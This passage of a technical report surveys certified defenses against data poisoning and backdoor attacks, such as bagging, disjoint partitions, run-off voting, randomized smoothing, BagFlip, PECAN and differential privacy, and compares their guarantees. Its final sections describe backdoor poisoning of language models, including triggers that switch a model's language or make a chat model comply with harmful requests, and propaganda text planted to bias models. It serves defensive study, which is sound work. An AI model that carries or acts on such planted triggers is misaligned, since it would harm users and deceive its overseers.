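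Inserting or deleting an example affects at most one model per hash function, and modifying one affects at most two. With 60,000 examples and subsets of 100, one hash function produces 600 models, and an inserted example affects one of them. Two hash functions produce 1,200 models, and an inserted example affects two, which is the same share of the vote. With only 700 of those models, an inserted example could still affect two, which is nearly twice the share. A defender should therefore train a model on every subset that each hash function produces.

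Even then, extra models bring little benefit. On a dataset about a bank's telephone marketing, with each model trained on 5% of the data, Chen and colleagues certified 4,686 of 10,000 predictions against attacks that can affect a quarter of the votes when they used 20 models, and 4,626 when they used 40. On image data, certified robustness was highest when all the models came from a single hash function.

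Hashing has a much larger advantage over drawing subsets at random. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment with 100 models, it raised the number of predictions with an exact certificate from 7,548 to 9,080 against five modified images, and from none to 8,249 against ten. One hash function is enough at these settings, so the improvement comes from using a plain partition, which puts every image in exactly one subset. Random draws put some images in several subsets, so an attacker can affect several models by modifying one of those images.

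### A second round of voting

When a model votes for a third class, a majority vote makes no use of how that model ranks the two leading classes. A neural network computes a score for every class, so this information is available at no extra cost. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, use it to hold a second round:

1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes go through.
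2. Every model then votes for whichever of those two classes it scores higher, and the majority wins.

Suppose seven models split three for "cat", two for "dog", one for "deer" and one for "bird", and ties go to "cat". In an ordinary vote, an attacker who switches one model from "cat" to "dog" changes the result. But if the models that voted for "deer" and "bird" both score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the second round five to two, and still wins four to three if one vote switches. As long as "cat" would also comfortably beat "deer" or "bird" in a second round, the attacker has to control two models.

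The proof is longer than for a majority vote because the attacker has more options. One is to eliminate the winner in the first round, which requires two other classes to overtake it. Each switched vote closes the gap to one of them by two and the gap to the other by one. If the gaps are a and b, the number of votes the attacker needs is

T(a, b) = 1 + min(T(a − 1, b − 2), T(a − 2, b − 1)),

and once either gap is 1 or 0, T is half the larger gap, rounded up. For example, a rival that wins ties can erase a lead of four with two switched votes, while two such rivals need three between them.

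The attacker can also beat the winner in the second round. The runner-up only needs enough models to switch their votes to it there, but any other class must first overtake the runner-up to qualify. The attacker's best move can therefore be to take votes away from the class in second place. The defender calculates the fewest changes that each kind of attack needs, and the certified size is one less than the smallest of these numbers.

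A run-off has no effect when there are only two classes, so it wouldn't help a spam filter. It helps noticeably with ten classes. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 250, where r is the number of insertions and deletions.

| Method | Networks trained | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 40 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint parts, majority vote | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 9.3% |
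| Disjoint parts, run-off | 250 | 46.1% | 37.9% | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| Finite Aggregation (d = 16), majority vote | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| Finite Aggregation (d = 16), run-off | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% | 14.6% |
| 16 averaged networks per part, run-off | 4,000 | 46.9% | 39.5% | 25.5% | 15.0% |

From r = 20 upwards, disjoint parts with a run-off did better than Finite Aggregation with a majority vote. They also trained faster, with 250 networks taking about 3 hours on one GPU, while Finite Aggregation's 4,000 took about 47. The run-off helps most against larger attacks. Against small ones it can lower certified accuracy very slightly, because the second round relies on models that may classify the input poorly.

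The largest gain that *Run-Off Election* reports is about 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and r = 20. The run-off accounts for only 0.66 points of it. The method trains 32 networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores, and without the run-off it already reached a certified accuracy of 46.95%, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation. The benefit of averaging is uncertain too, since going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised certified accuracy from 26% to 47% on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on the traffic signs. Something else may have differed between those training runs.

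### The worst attack on a draw already made

Random subsets can also give an exact guarantee. After drawing them, the defender knows which examples each model received and can use this to search for the most damaging attack.

For example, each model in the five-model spam filter from the beginning of this report learned from two messages: 1 and 4, 2 and 9, 3 and 7, 7 and 10, and 5 and 6. If all five call an email legitimate, the worst single modification is to message 7, which can change two models' votes and leave a three-to-two majority for legitimate. Modifying messages 7 and 1 can change three votes and reverse the result, so the certified size is one.

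Suppose one of the five models votes "spam". If it is the model trained on messages 1 and 4, tampering with message 7 overturns the result, and the certified size is zero. But if it is the model trained on messages 3 and 7, the attacker gains only one vote by changing message 7, because that model already votes "spam". The vote becomes three to two, and the certified size is one. The original vote is four to one in both cases, so a certificate based only on the count would give both the same certified size.

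For realistic ensembles, Chen and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable P_i is 1 if the attacker modifies training example i and 0 if not, and the sum of all the P_i can be at most r. A model counts as reached if its subset contains any modified example. The worst case for a test input is then

- votes left for the winner = v_top − (reached models that voted for the winner)
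- votes for class j = v_j + (reached models that did not vote for j).

The program looks for the choice of P_i that changes the most predictions. For one test input, it either finds a damaging choice or proves that none exists. No certificate that uses only the subsets and the votes can be better.

This is a hard computation. If the vote is unanimous, the attacker needs the smallest set of examples that reaches more than half of the models, and finding it is a covering problem that computer scientists know to be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. (The paper's appendix argues for hardness by rewriting the program in a standard form that is itself hard to solve. That only shows that the program is no harder than the standard form, so the covering problem is the better argument.)

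With hashing, the attacker can reach at most a known number of models per hash function, so the program needs one variable per model instead of one per training example. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, this shrinks the search from 60,000 variables to 100.

The proof assumes that the same subsets would exist after the attack and that every model whose subset is unchanged would vote as before. The defender therefore has to fix the random seeds for sampling and training. Even then, the certificate for a random draw covers only modifications, because inserting or deleting an example can change the whole draw. Hash bagging covers modifications, insertions and deletions.

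In return, the guarantee applies to the models users actually get, even if the attacker knows the seed, and the defender doesn't have to abstain when the result is close.

### One attack against many predictions

An attacker has to choose a single poisoned dataset, but certificates for single inputs allow a different one for each input. This makes a big difference when several predictions are vulnerable in different ways.

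Suppose three models classify three emails by majority vote, and an attacker can control any one model. Each email gets two correct votes and one wrong one, with a different model wrong each time. The attacker can overturn any one of the three predictions, so certificates for single inputs protect none of them. But whichever model the attacker controls was already wrong about one email, so controlling it cannot change that prediction, and at most two of the three can fail together.

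A collective certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions in a set will survive any one attack. It is computed by solving the same integer program with all the test inputs included at once. On a dataset of electricity prices, with 20 hashed subsets and an attack that inserts or deletes one example, certificates for single inputs failed to guarantee 142 of 10,000 predictions. The collective certificate showed that no single attack could change more than 85 of the 10,000.

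With only two classes, Chen and colleagues could solve the program exactly within about 100 seconds. With ten classes they couldn't, so they divided the test set into groups, solved each group separately and added up the changed predictions. The total is an upper limit because choosing a new attack for each group can only help the attacker. Groups of one give the usual certificates for single inputs, and larger groups come closer to the true collective figure. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the test set.

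The best group size depends on the time available. With unlimited time, solving the whole test set as one program would give the strongest result. Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per input, after which the solver returns the best limit it has proved. On CIFAR-10 with 50 hashed subsets and r = 5, certificates for single inputs covered 7,268 of 10,000 predictions. Solving the whole test set as one program raised this to 7,428, and solving it in groups raised it to 7,854. The share of the test set that was both correctly predicted and guaranteed rose from 58.6% to 61.5%.

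The difference is smaller when the attacker can change only one example. Finite Aggregation reports 67.9% for single inputs and 68.8% for the whole test set on CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint parts. The difference also tends to shrink for very large attacks, since an attacker who controls many models can usually find one attack that breaks most of the vulnerable predictions.

A collective certificate doesn't identify which predictions will survive. It suits a defender who wants to guarantee a system's overall accuracy, but it's no use to the contractor whose one bid must reach the inbox. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about loans and parole, where a guarantee that covers most people is little comfort to someone who might not be covered.

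### Calculating the vote instead of sampling it

Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the ideal vote but avoid estimating it from a sample. Their method protects against changed labels, and it randomizes the labels instead of drawing subsets. Each model would train on the whole dataset after every label had been flipped independently with some small probability u. The ideal vote is the class that most of these models would predict.

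For a neural network, the defender would have to train many models to find out. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. With training labels y_i that are 0 or 1, its score for a new input is the sum of a_i × y_i, where the weights a_i depend only on the training examples' features and the new input. The classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least one half. The defender can compute the weights once and never has to retrain.

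Random label flips then turn the score into a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often such a sum falls on the wrong side of a threshold. For any t above zero,

P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) × (the product over all i of the average of e^(−t·a_i·y_i)).

The defender chooses the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. This gives a lower limit p on the winner's share of the ideal vote. It is a limit and not the exact share, but it involves no sampling, so there is no failure probability. The prediction is safe against r flipped labels if

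r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2u) ln(u/(1 − u))).

A tighter version of this formula, which takes longer to compute, certifies about twice as many flips.

The calculation matters a lot here because label noise requires vote shares extremely close to 1. With u = 0.12, certifying 20 flips by the formula requires a share within about 10^−27 of 1. A thousand unanimous models can establish a share of at most 0.993, which certifies one flip. The Chernoff limit can certify 20 flips, which sampling could never do, but the researchers needed a high-precision arithmetic library to compute such small numbers.

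In a test on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker who flipped up to 23 labels could change the undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of the test images. With the same number of flips, the method guaranteed a correct answer on 81.3% of them. The protection lowers accuracy somewhat. The method was 94.5% accurate at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

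The amount of noise has to suit the task. More noise reduces the vote share needed to certify a prediction against a given number of flips, but it also makes the models worse. On the harder datasets, certified accuracy was higher with less noise.

The main restriction is that the classifier must be linear, so it needs good features. Rosenfeld and colleagues took them from networks trained on other images or without labels, so that flipped labels couldn't affect them. Levine and Feizi's partition of the labels allows any deterministic learner, and it more than doubled the linear method's result on CIFAR-10.

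Newer certificates that analyze the internals of the models trained on each part of the data could help most where the data are too sparse to split into many parts. For example, when an attacker can poison both the labels and the links of a citation network, the method in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* can use only about ten parts, and it certifies almost no predictions against even one change.

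LabelCert, a 2025 method, calculates exactly how many label flips a very wide neural network can withstand, but it can handle only a few hundred training examples. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 and applied it to the model trained on each part of a partition. They calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote to each other class, then find the combination of vote changes that alters the overall result with the fewest total flips. With ten parts, this certified a median of up to 26.5% more flips than counting the votes of models trained on 1,000 parts.

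## Attacks that alter examples slightly or also alter the test input

The certificates for random subsets and partitions treat every model that trains on a changed example as if the attacker controlled its prediction, however small the change. This is too pessimistic when an attacker can alter only a few pixels of each image, perhaps to avoid notice. The certificates also don't cover changes to the test input. Random noise can help with both problems, though it lowers accuracy somewhat.

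### How noise hides a small change

Suppose the training images consist of black and white pixels, and the defender flips each pixel with probability 0.2 before training. An attacker turns one black pixel white. After the random flips, the probability that this pixel is black falls from 80% to 20%, and the probability that it is white rises from 20% to 80%. The two distributions overlap by 40%, so the change can affect at most 60% of the votes from models whose training sample includes the image. The plain certificate assumes that it affects all of them.

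The noise also damages clean data by flipping about 157 of the 784 pixels in every MNIST digit. Stronger noise hides larger changes but makes the models worse. If the attacker can replace the whole image, the noise needed to hide the change would leave the models nothing to learn from.

### Why a trigger needs a stronger guarantee

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model responds to a trigger, and later adds the trigger to a test input. For example, an attacker can add a particular line of code to some harmless programs in a malware detector's training set. The detector learns to treat that line as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then includes it in malware. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) note in *RAB* that a backdoored model usually performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs, which makes the attack hard to detect.

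A poisoning certificate for the original malware file x doesn't apply to the altered file x′, which has the extra line, but the defender can compute a new certificate for x′. This proves that h(D′, x′) = h(D, x′), so a model trained on clean data would have given the same answer. But the trigger might cause that clean model to misclassify x′ too. A full backdoor certificate must prove that h(D′, x′) = h(D, x) for every x′ that the attacker can make from x.

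*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) reports a test of an attack that poisoned 0.1% of EMBER, a dataset of 600,000 programs for training malware detectors, and changed up to three of the 2,351 features of each malware file at test time. An undefended network classified 67% of these files as harmless. A plain partition defense, in which models trained on 3,000 separate parts of the data vote, still classified 34% as harmless. Its certificates for those answers covered as much poison as the attack used, so the same vote trained on clean data would have made the same errors. The certificates were correct, but they didn't rule out that the changes to the test files caused these errors.

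### Noise on the whole training set

RAB adds Gaussian noise to the features of every training example, trains many models on separately noised copies of the full dataset and lets them vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves each of r examples by a distance of at most ε, the prediction is safe when

ε√r < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_runner-up)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 1/28.

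The guarantee is the weaker kind, which compares clean and poisoned training on the same triggered input. It also covers only changes to features, because the "clean" dataset in the comparison keeps any labels the attacker has changed. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still defeat the defence.

The larger problem is that every model trains on every poisoned example. With noise of σ = 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models in a two-class task certifies the prediction against changes to only six training images, each moved by a distance of 1. Certifying it against a hundred times as many would take ten times as much noise.

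### BagFlip: random subsets with random flips

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, combined noise with random subsets, so that each model meets only a few poisoned examples and the noise has less to hide. The method works on features that take a limited number of values, such as black and white pixels:

1. Draw s training examples with replacement.
2. Keep each feature value with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with a different value at random. If the attacker can change labels, treat them in the same way.
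3. Train a base classifier on the result.
4. If the attacker can add a trigger, apply the same noise to a copy of the test input before classifying it.
5. Repeat with fresh randomness and count the votes.

The certificate again uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the arrangement of votes that is worst for the top class. The number of possible noisy datasets is enormous, but the calculation can group them by how many altered examples the subset contains and by how many more features differ from the original data than from the attacker's version. All the outcomes in a group are equally informative about whether an attack took place, so the defender can treat each group as a unit.

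Even so, the full calculation for MNIST took 85 hours. This fell to two hours when subsets with unusually many altered examples were ignored and their small probability was subtracted from the guarantee. The calculation for plain bagging takes 16 seconds. Training the 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one GPU, with or without the noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can change one pixel of each poisoned training image but not the test input. All three ensembles use subsets of 100.

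| Poisoned images | Plain bagging | BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 300 | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| 600 | 0% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| 1,200 | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |

Plain bagging can't certify any prediction here against more than about 400 altered images, even with a unanimous vote. BagFlip can, because an altered image no longer gives the attacker full control of a model. But this advantage depends on limiting the attacker to one pixel per image. If the attacker can change eight pixels per image, plain bagging does better than BagFlip with ρ = 0.8, and plain bagging's guarantee also covers any larger change to those images.

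BagFlip also gave much stronger backdoor certificates than earlier methods. One test was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with one pixel changed in each poisoned image and in the test image. BagFlip certified 84.6% of the test images at ρ = 0.8 when 3% of the training set was poisoned, while RAB's published results fall to zero by the time 1.5% is poisoned. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes an earlier method that randomly flips features and labels across the whole training set. Its certificates would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for full MNIST, and its published test used 100 training examples.

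Zhang and colleagues report certified sizes close to zero for backdoor attacks on two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, where the models can't tolerate enough noise.

### Four budgets and one sum

BagFlip ties its certificate to one type of noise and one way of measuring changes. In their more general framework, Rose and Oprea let the defender set four separate limits on the attacker:

- the number of training examples changed, r
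- the distance that the features of each changed example can move, ε
- the change allowed to each label
- the distance that the test input can move, ε_test.

The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them. The defender draws a random subset of the examples and adds noise to their features and, if necessary, to their labels and the test input. Training and voting then proceed as usual.

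The certificate bounds how far the attack can shift the distribution of the noisy data that a model receives. The simplest measure of this shift is total variation distance, the most that the attack can change the probability of any event. This distance replaces the hit probability in the margin test, so the margin must exceed twice the distance.

Let m be the number of altered examples in a subset. The framework bounds the distance separately for each m, then averages over how often each m occurs:

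total variation distance ≤ P(0)δ(0) + P(1)δ(1) + … + P(s)δ(s).

When the defender draws with replacement, P(m) is the binomial probability of m altered examples in s draws, each with probability r/n. For Gaussian noise and no trigger,

δ(m) = 2Φ(ε√m / 2σ) − 1.

A subset with no altered examples adds nothing to the sum, because δ(0) = 0. If the attacker can make unlimited changes, δ(m) is 1 for every m above 0, and the sum becomes the hit probability from plain bagging. If ε is limited, each altered example counts as less than one fully corrupted model.

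The next table applies the formula to n = 60,000, s = 100, r = 100 and σ = 0.5.

| Largest change to each example (ε) | The margin must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.294 |
| Unlimited | 0.307 |

Most of the benefit is gone by ε = 2. Rose and Oprea found the same in their MNIST experiments, where certificates at a budget of 2 were almost identical to those for unlimited changes. The noisy models are also less accurate than plain ones, so the defender can end up worse off.

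If the attacker can also add a trigger, ε²m + ε_test² takes the place of ε²m, and the formula becomes

δ(m) = 2Φ(√(ε²m + ε_test²) / 2σ) − 1.

δ(0) is no longer zero because the trigger reaches every model, including the 85% in this example that trained on clean subsets. If σ = 1 and the training and test changes each have a limit of 1, the margin must exceed 0.121 without the trigger and, using total variation distance, 0.811 with it.

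A finer measure lowers this requirement. An attack may make some outcomes slightly more likely and others far more likely, and a single distance doesn't distinguish between the two. Hockey-stick divergences measure how far the probability of an event after the attack can exceed β times its probability before the attack, for any chosen β. Using all values of β reduces the requirement to about 0.71 in a two-class task. The trigger alone accounts for 0.68, so almost all of the requirement comes from the change to the test input.

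The framework reproduces BagFlip's certificate exactly and also shows that real models may withstand more poison than it covers. The bound, which BagFlip presents as tight, assumes that a model has access to its examples' positions in the training list, but real models don't have this information.

### What the framework certifies in practice

The strongest backdoor result is for telling handwritten 1s from 7s when the attacker can change each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of at most 1. With 2% of the training set (about 260 images) poisoned, certified accuracy was still over 45%. RAB certified nothing when more than 0.5% was poisoned.

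The difference arises because a random subset of 100 images contains about two of the 260 poisoned ones, whereas each RAB model trains on all of them. The noise needed to hide the poison grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images, so RAB would need roughly eleven times as much noise, far too much for the models to learn anything.

Noise on the labels helped only in two-class tasks. In classifying 1s and 7s, strong noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, it gave no improvement over plain bagging. An image remains recognisable when many pixels are wrong because the other pixels carry similar information, but each example has only one label.

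Rose and Oprea acknowledge that they don't yet understand how best to balance smaller subsets against stronger noise, but they recommend small subsets and no noise when the attacker can make large changes. In *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) instead try to remove small changes before training. They clean the training images with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

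### PECAN: certifying each model of a partition

PECAN gives a deterministic guarantee against backdoors without adding noise to the training data. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, it partitions the training set and trains one network on each part. For each test input, it then uses a verification method to try to prove, for each network, that no permitted trigger can change the network's answer. One such method, CROWN-IBP, computes bounds on the network's outputs across all permitted inputs at once. If the proof fails for a network, that network abstains.

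Let N1 be the number of networks with a proven vote for the winner, N2 the number with a proven vote for the rival, and N3 the number that abstain. In the worst case, the trigger gives the attacker all the abstaining networks and each insertion or deletion switches one more vote. The certified size is therefore

(N1 − N2 − N3) / 2, rounded down,

after subtracting 1 from the lead if the rival would win a tie.

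Suppose 800 of 1,200 networks provably classify a file as malware, 100 provably classify it as harmless and 300 abstain. If ties go to "malware", the certified size is 200. It would be 500 if the attacker couldn't add a trigger and the 300 had also voted "malware". As in Deep Partition Aggregation, each modification counts as two changes.

The paper takes N2 from the class that comes second in the ordinary vote. With more than two classes, a lower-ranked class may have more proven votes, and the formula can then overstate the certified size. Using the highest proven count among all classes except the winner avoids this.

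Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip for attacks that change one feature of the test input. On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN had higher certified accuracy at every attack size and similar ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, PECAN had higher certified accuracy at every attack size with 3,000 parts, but only up to 0.42% poisoning (about 250 modified images) with 1,200 parts and up to 0.23% with 600. PECAN computed the certificates in seconds, while BagFlip took eight hours to prepare its lookup table.

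PECAN's comparison slightly favors BagFlip, because PECAN also covers insertions and deletions. But PECAN still certifies only small attacks on CIFAR-10 and EMBER, and proofs for large networks are slow. With one of the stronger verification methods, verifying a single image from a reduced version of ImageNet took 42 minutes for an ensemble of one hundred networks.

In the EMBER attack described earlier, PECAN let through only 2.2% of the triggered malware, compared with 34% for the plain partition. If the certificates are valid, the attack didn't cause even those errors, because a vote of models trained on clean data would have misclassified the original files. However, PECAN abstained on 68% of the triggered malware. On ordinary test files, it gave a correct, certified answer only 42% of the time and abstained 56% of the time, so a detector like this would need another way to handle more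 than half of its files.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the output of a computation. It was developed to protect personal data, but the same limit applies to a poisoned example. DP-SGD, a common way to train a private model, selects examples at random at each training step, caps each one's influence on the update and adds Gaussian noise to the total. A poisoned example can still be used in training every model, but its effect is limited, whereas with training on random subsets, most models never see the example.

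Saxena and colleagues (May 2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, turn these limits into backdoor certificates. They describe each random step by its privacy profile, which contains the same information as the hockey-stick divergences in Rose and Oprea's framework. Standard privacy software can combine the profiles of all the training steps with the profile of the noise on the test input, so the defender doesn't need a new proof for each combination.

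For an attacker who can insert or delete up to r examples, the method checks each possible split between insertions and deletions separately, which gives a stronger certificate than treating all the cases alike. Saxena and colleagues also correct an earlier privacy-based certificate from 2023, which didn't account for how the attacker's influence on an update grows with the number of poisoned examples. With DP-SGD, the defender must still train many models to estimate the vote, and the guarantee weakens with more training passes over the data.

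The same approach also works for a partition with noise on the test input. If an attack reaches r of the k parts, and δ limits the effect of the trigger on the noisy input, the combined limit is

r/k + (1 − r/k)δ.

For example, if ten of a hundred parts are poisoned and δ = 0.2, the combined limit is 0.28, so a margin above 0.56 is enough. The defender trains the hundred models once and reuses them for every input. The defender has to estimate the vote from random noisy copies of each input, so the guarantee again has a failure probability, but this avoids the slow proofs that PECAN needs for each network.

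## Deciding between a probabilistic and a deterministic guarantee

When the attacker can't alter the test input, the defender has two main options. A vote among models trained on random subsets of the training data gives a certificate that has some probability of being wrong, while a vote among models trained on disjoint parts of the data gives a deterministic one. Which option certifies more for the same amount of training depends on how lopsided the votes are, how many models the defender trains and what the attacker can do to a training example.

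### Certified sizes at equal training cost

Levine and Feizi expected estimation error to cancel much of the theoretical advantage of random subsets, because every vote requires training a model. In their label-flipping example, with 60,000 training images and 50 labels per model, a partition has 1,200 parts. The same computation would train 1,200 models on random subsets of 50.

The table shows how many flipped labels each scheme certifies for one input in a two-class task. Alpha is 0.001, the defender chose the class to test before seeing the votes, and ties in the partition go to the winner.

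| Share of the 1,200 votes | Random subsets | Disjoint parts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68 | 120 |
| 70% | 205 | 240 |
| 80% | 363 | 360 |
| 90% | 552 | 480 |
| 100% | 812 | 600 |

At a 60% vote share, random subsets certify fewer flips than the partition because of estimation error. The defender can rely only on a share of 0.555, which cuts the margin from 0.2 to 0.11. With exact vote shares, random subsets would certify 126 flips, slightly more than the partition. But to certify even 120 from a sample, the defender would need about 100,000 models.

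With a unanimous vote, estimation error removes only 13 of the 825 certifiable flips. The partition certifies fewer flips in this case because its union bound assumes that no two flips land in the same part. Sixty-three unanimous models trained on random subsets can certify 600 flips, the most that 1,200 disjoint parts can certify.

The two schemes give equal certificates when the winning class has about 80% of the vote. If the defender certifies 10,000 inputs with the same models and divides alpha among them, that share rises to about 87%, because the partition's certificates don't depend on alpha and stay the same.

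With fewer than about 60 models, the partition certifies more label flips than the random scheme at every vote share. For example, with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 1,000 labels per model, a unanimous vote of 50 models certifies 25 flips under the partition and about 23 under the random scheme. If only 30 of the 50 models agree, the partition certifies five flips and the random scheme abstains.

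The partition does best against label flips. Against insertions, 1,200 random subsets certify slightly more than the partition even at a 60% vote (126 insertions versus 120) and many more at unanimity (830 versus 600). If the attacker alters the content of examples and the hash depends on that content, the partition certifies only 60 altered examples at a 60% vote and 300 at unanimity, while random subsets certify 68 and 812.

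These figures assume that both ensembles split their votes in the same way. This is roughly true when the models train on subsets of equal size, but a hash makes some parts larger than others. A model tends to lose more accuracy from missing examples than it gains from extra ones, so uneven parts lower accuracy on average. In the label-flipping variant on MNIST with 1,200 parts, Levine and Feizi found that equal parts raised the average accuracy of the individual models from 78.6% to 80.8% and the median certified size from 460 to 485.

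A defender can find out which rows of the table matter by training a small pilot ensemble and looking at its votes on validation inputs.

### Converting published figures to the same units

Jia and colleagues count a modified example once, while Levine and Feizi count it twice, so an attack that modifies 100 images has r = 100 on the first scale and r = 200 on the second.

Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at r = 100, with r measured on their own scale. The next table gives the results that *Run-Off Election* reports for a partition with 1,200 parts.

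| Insertions or deletions | Equivalent number of modified images | Certified accuracy with disjoint parts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 92.1% |
| 200 | 100 | 86.5% |
| 300 | 150 | 77.1% |
| 400 | 200 | 61.8% |
| 500 | 250 | 32.4% |

Against 100 modified images, the random scheme is 4.6 points ahead of the partition scheme, although the partition scheme appears one point better if both papers are read at r = 100. A second round of voting raises the partition scheme's figure only to 87.5%.

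The conversion also helps the random scheme against pure insertions. Any vote with a wide enough margin to survive 100 modifications of the MNIST training set can also survive 160 insertions, so the 91.1% also applies to 160 insertions. The partition's figure for 160 insertions is between 92.1%, its figure for 100, and 86.5%, its figure for 200.

This still isn't a controlled comparison, because the random scheme's models each had twice as much data and the two groups used different networks. The partition's figure would be 92.1% if the hash used a permanent identifier for each image. In the random scheme's favour, its result holds for the whole test set at once with 99.9% confidence.

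*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* makes the same kind of comparison for CIFAR-10 without converting the units. It reports certified accuracies of over 46% at r = 10 and about 34% at r = 20 for disjoint parts, compared with under 40% and under 25% for random subsets. It concludes that disjoint parts typically work better. The paper justifies the comparison on the grounds that all the methods cover insertions, supposedly the most practical attack. But the random scheme's figures are for mixed attacks, which are harder to withstand.

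If those figures come from Jia and colleagues' default subsets of 500 images, the same votes also certify robustness to 17 and 30 insertions. At 30 insertions, a partition with 250 parts certifies 25.8%, which is hardly different from "less than 25%". Most of the apparent advantage may therefore come from the difference in units.

Certificates based on noise need an even larger correction. Jia and colleagues compared their method with one that randomly flips features and labels and certifies a total number of changed values. Replacing one MNIST training image can change 785 values (784 pixels and the label), so a certificate against 700 changed values doesn't cover even one replaced image.

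After this conversion, the noise method certified no predictions at r = 50 when distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, and a method based on differential privacy also certified none. Training on random subsets of 50 examples gave a certified accuracy of 96.95%. It also took less time, because the other two methods train every model on the full dataset.

### When each model is expensive

A partition-based defense needs at least 500 models to certify a prediction against 250 insertions, and all of them have to agree. If one model in ten disagrees, the defense needs about 625. Random ablation can use far fewer, because the number of models affects only how well the defender can estimate the vote.

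With 60,000 training examples and subsets of 50, the margin has to exceed 0.231 for a prediction to withstand 250 insertions. Fifteen unanimous models are enough to establish such a margin at alpha = 0.001, and so are 30 models if 27 of them agree. To certify 10,000 inputs at the same overall confidence, the defender needs 34 unanimous models. A smaller ensemble also saves computation after training, since every model has to process every new input.

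However, the guarantee covers only the ideal vote. Suppose every possible model originally classified an email as legitimate. After 250 insertions, as few as 81% may still do so. The ideal vote would still be "legitimate" by a wide margin, but a new ensemble of 15 models is too small to confirm this reliably. The test that Cohen and colleagues use to decide whether to answer would require 14 of the 15 to agree, so at 81% the ensemble would abstain about 80% of the time.

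A small ensemble is also easy to attack if the attacker knows which examples it uses. With 15 models, the attacker can control a majority by modifying eight examples, one in each of eight subsets.

Training a few models on small subsets also leaves most of the data unused. Fifteen subsets of 50 examples contain at most 750 of the 60,000. This is reasonable if each model is good enough on its own, but on a harder task the votes would probably split, and the defender would need more models or larger subsets.

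### The 250-document attack on language models

Language models are the most expensive models to train. The number 250 comes from the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues tested on language models. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents.

They found the same pattern with other attacks. One made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger. Another poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, so that it complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack.

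A certificate against 250 documents would severely limit the size of the models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 20 per parameter. Each model in a random ensemble could train on at most about 1/360 of that text, which at the same ratio is enough for about 36 million parameters. If the text were split into 500 disjoint parts, each part would be enough for 26 million. The defender would replace one large model with hundreds of very small ones, or with a few dozen if the random scheme's weaker guarantee is acceptable.

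The real protection might be much stronger than the certificate. 250 documents spread over 500 parts average one for every two models, and 100 documents weren't enough to poison any single model in these experiments. If the small models also needed more than 100 each, an attacker would need over 25,000 documents to control a majority. This is speculative, because the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters.

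Other kinds of poison may not follow the same rule. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes experiments with text planted in public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference for the favoured entity rose from 55.3% without poison to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. At a given share, the effect was roughly the same for models of different sizes, especially at the higher shares. This result does not settle whether the share matters more than the count for this kind of poison.

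Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The effect of poison in the early training data can therefore fade before users see the model, but a certificate can't be based on this.

### Certificates for generated text

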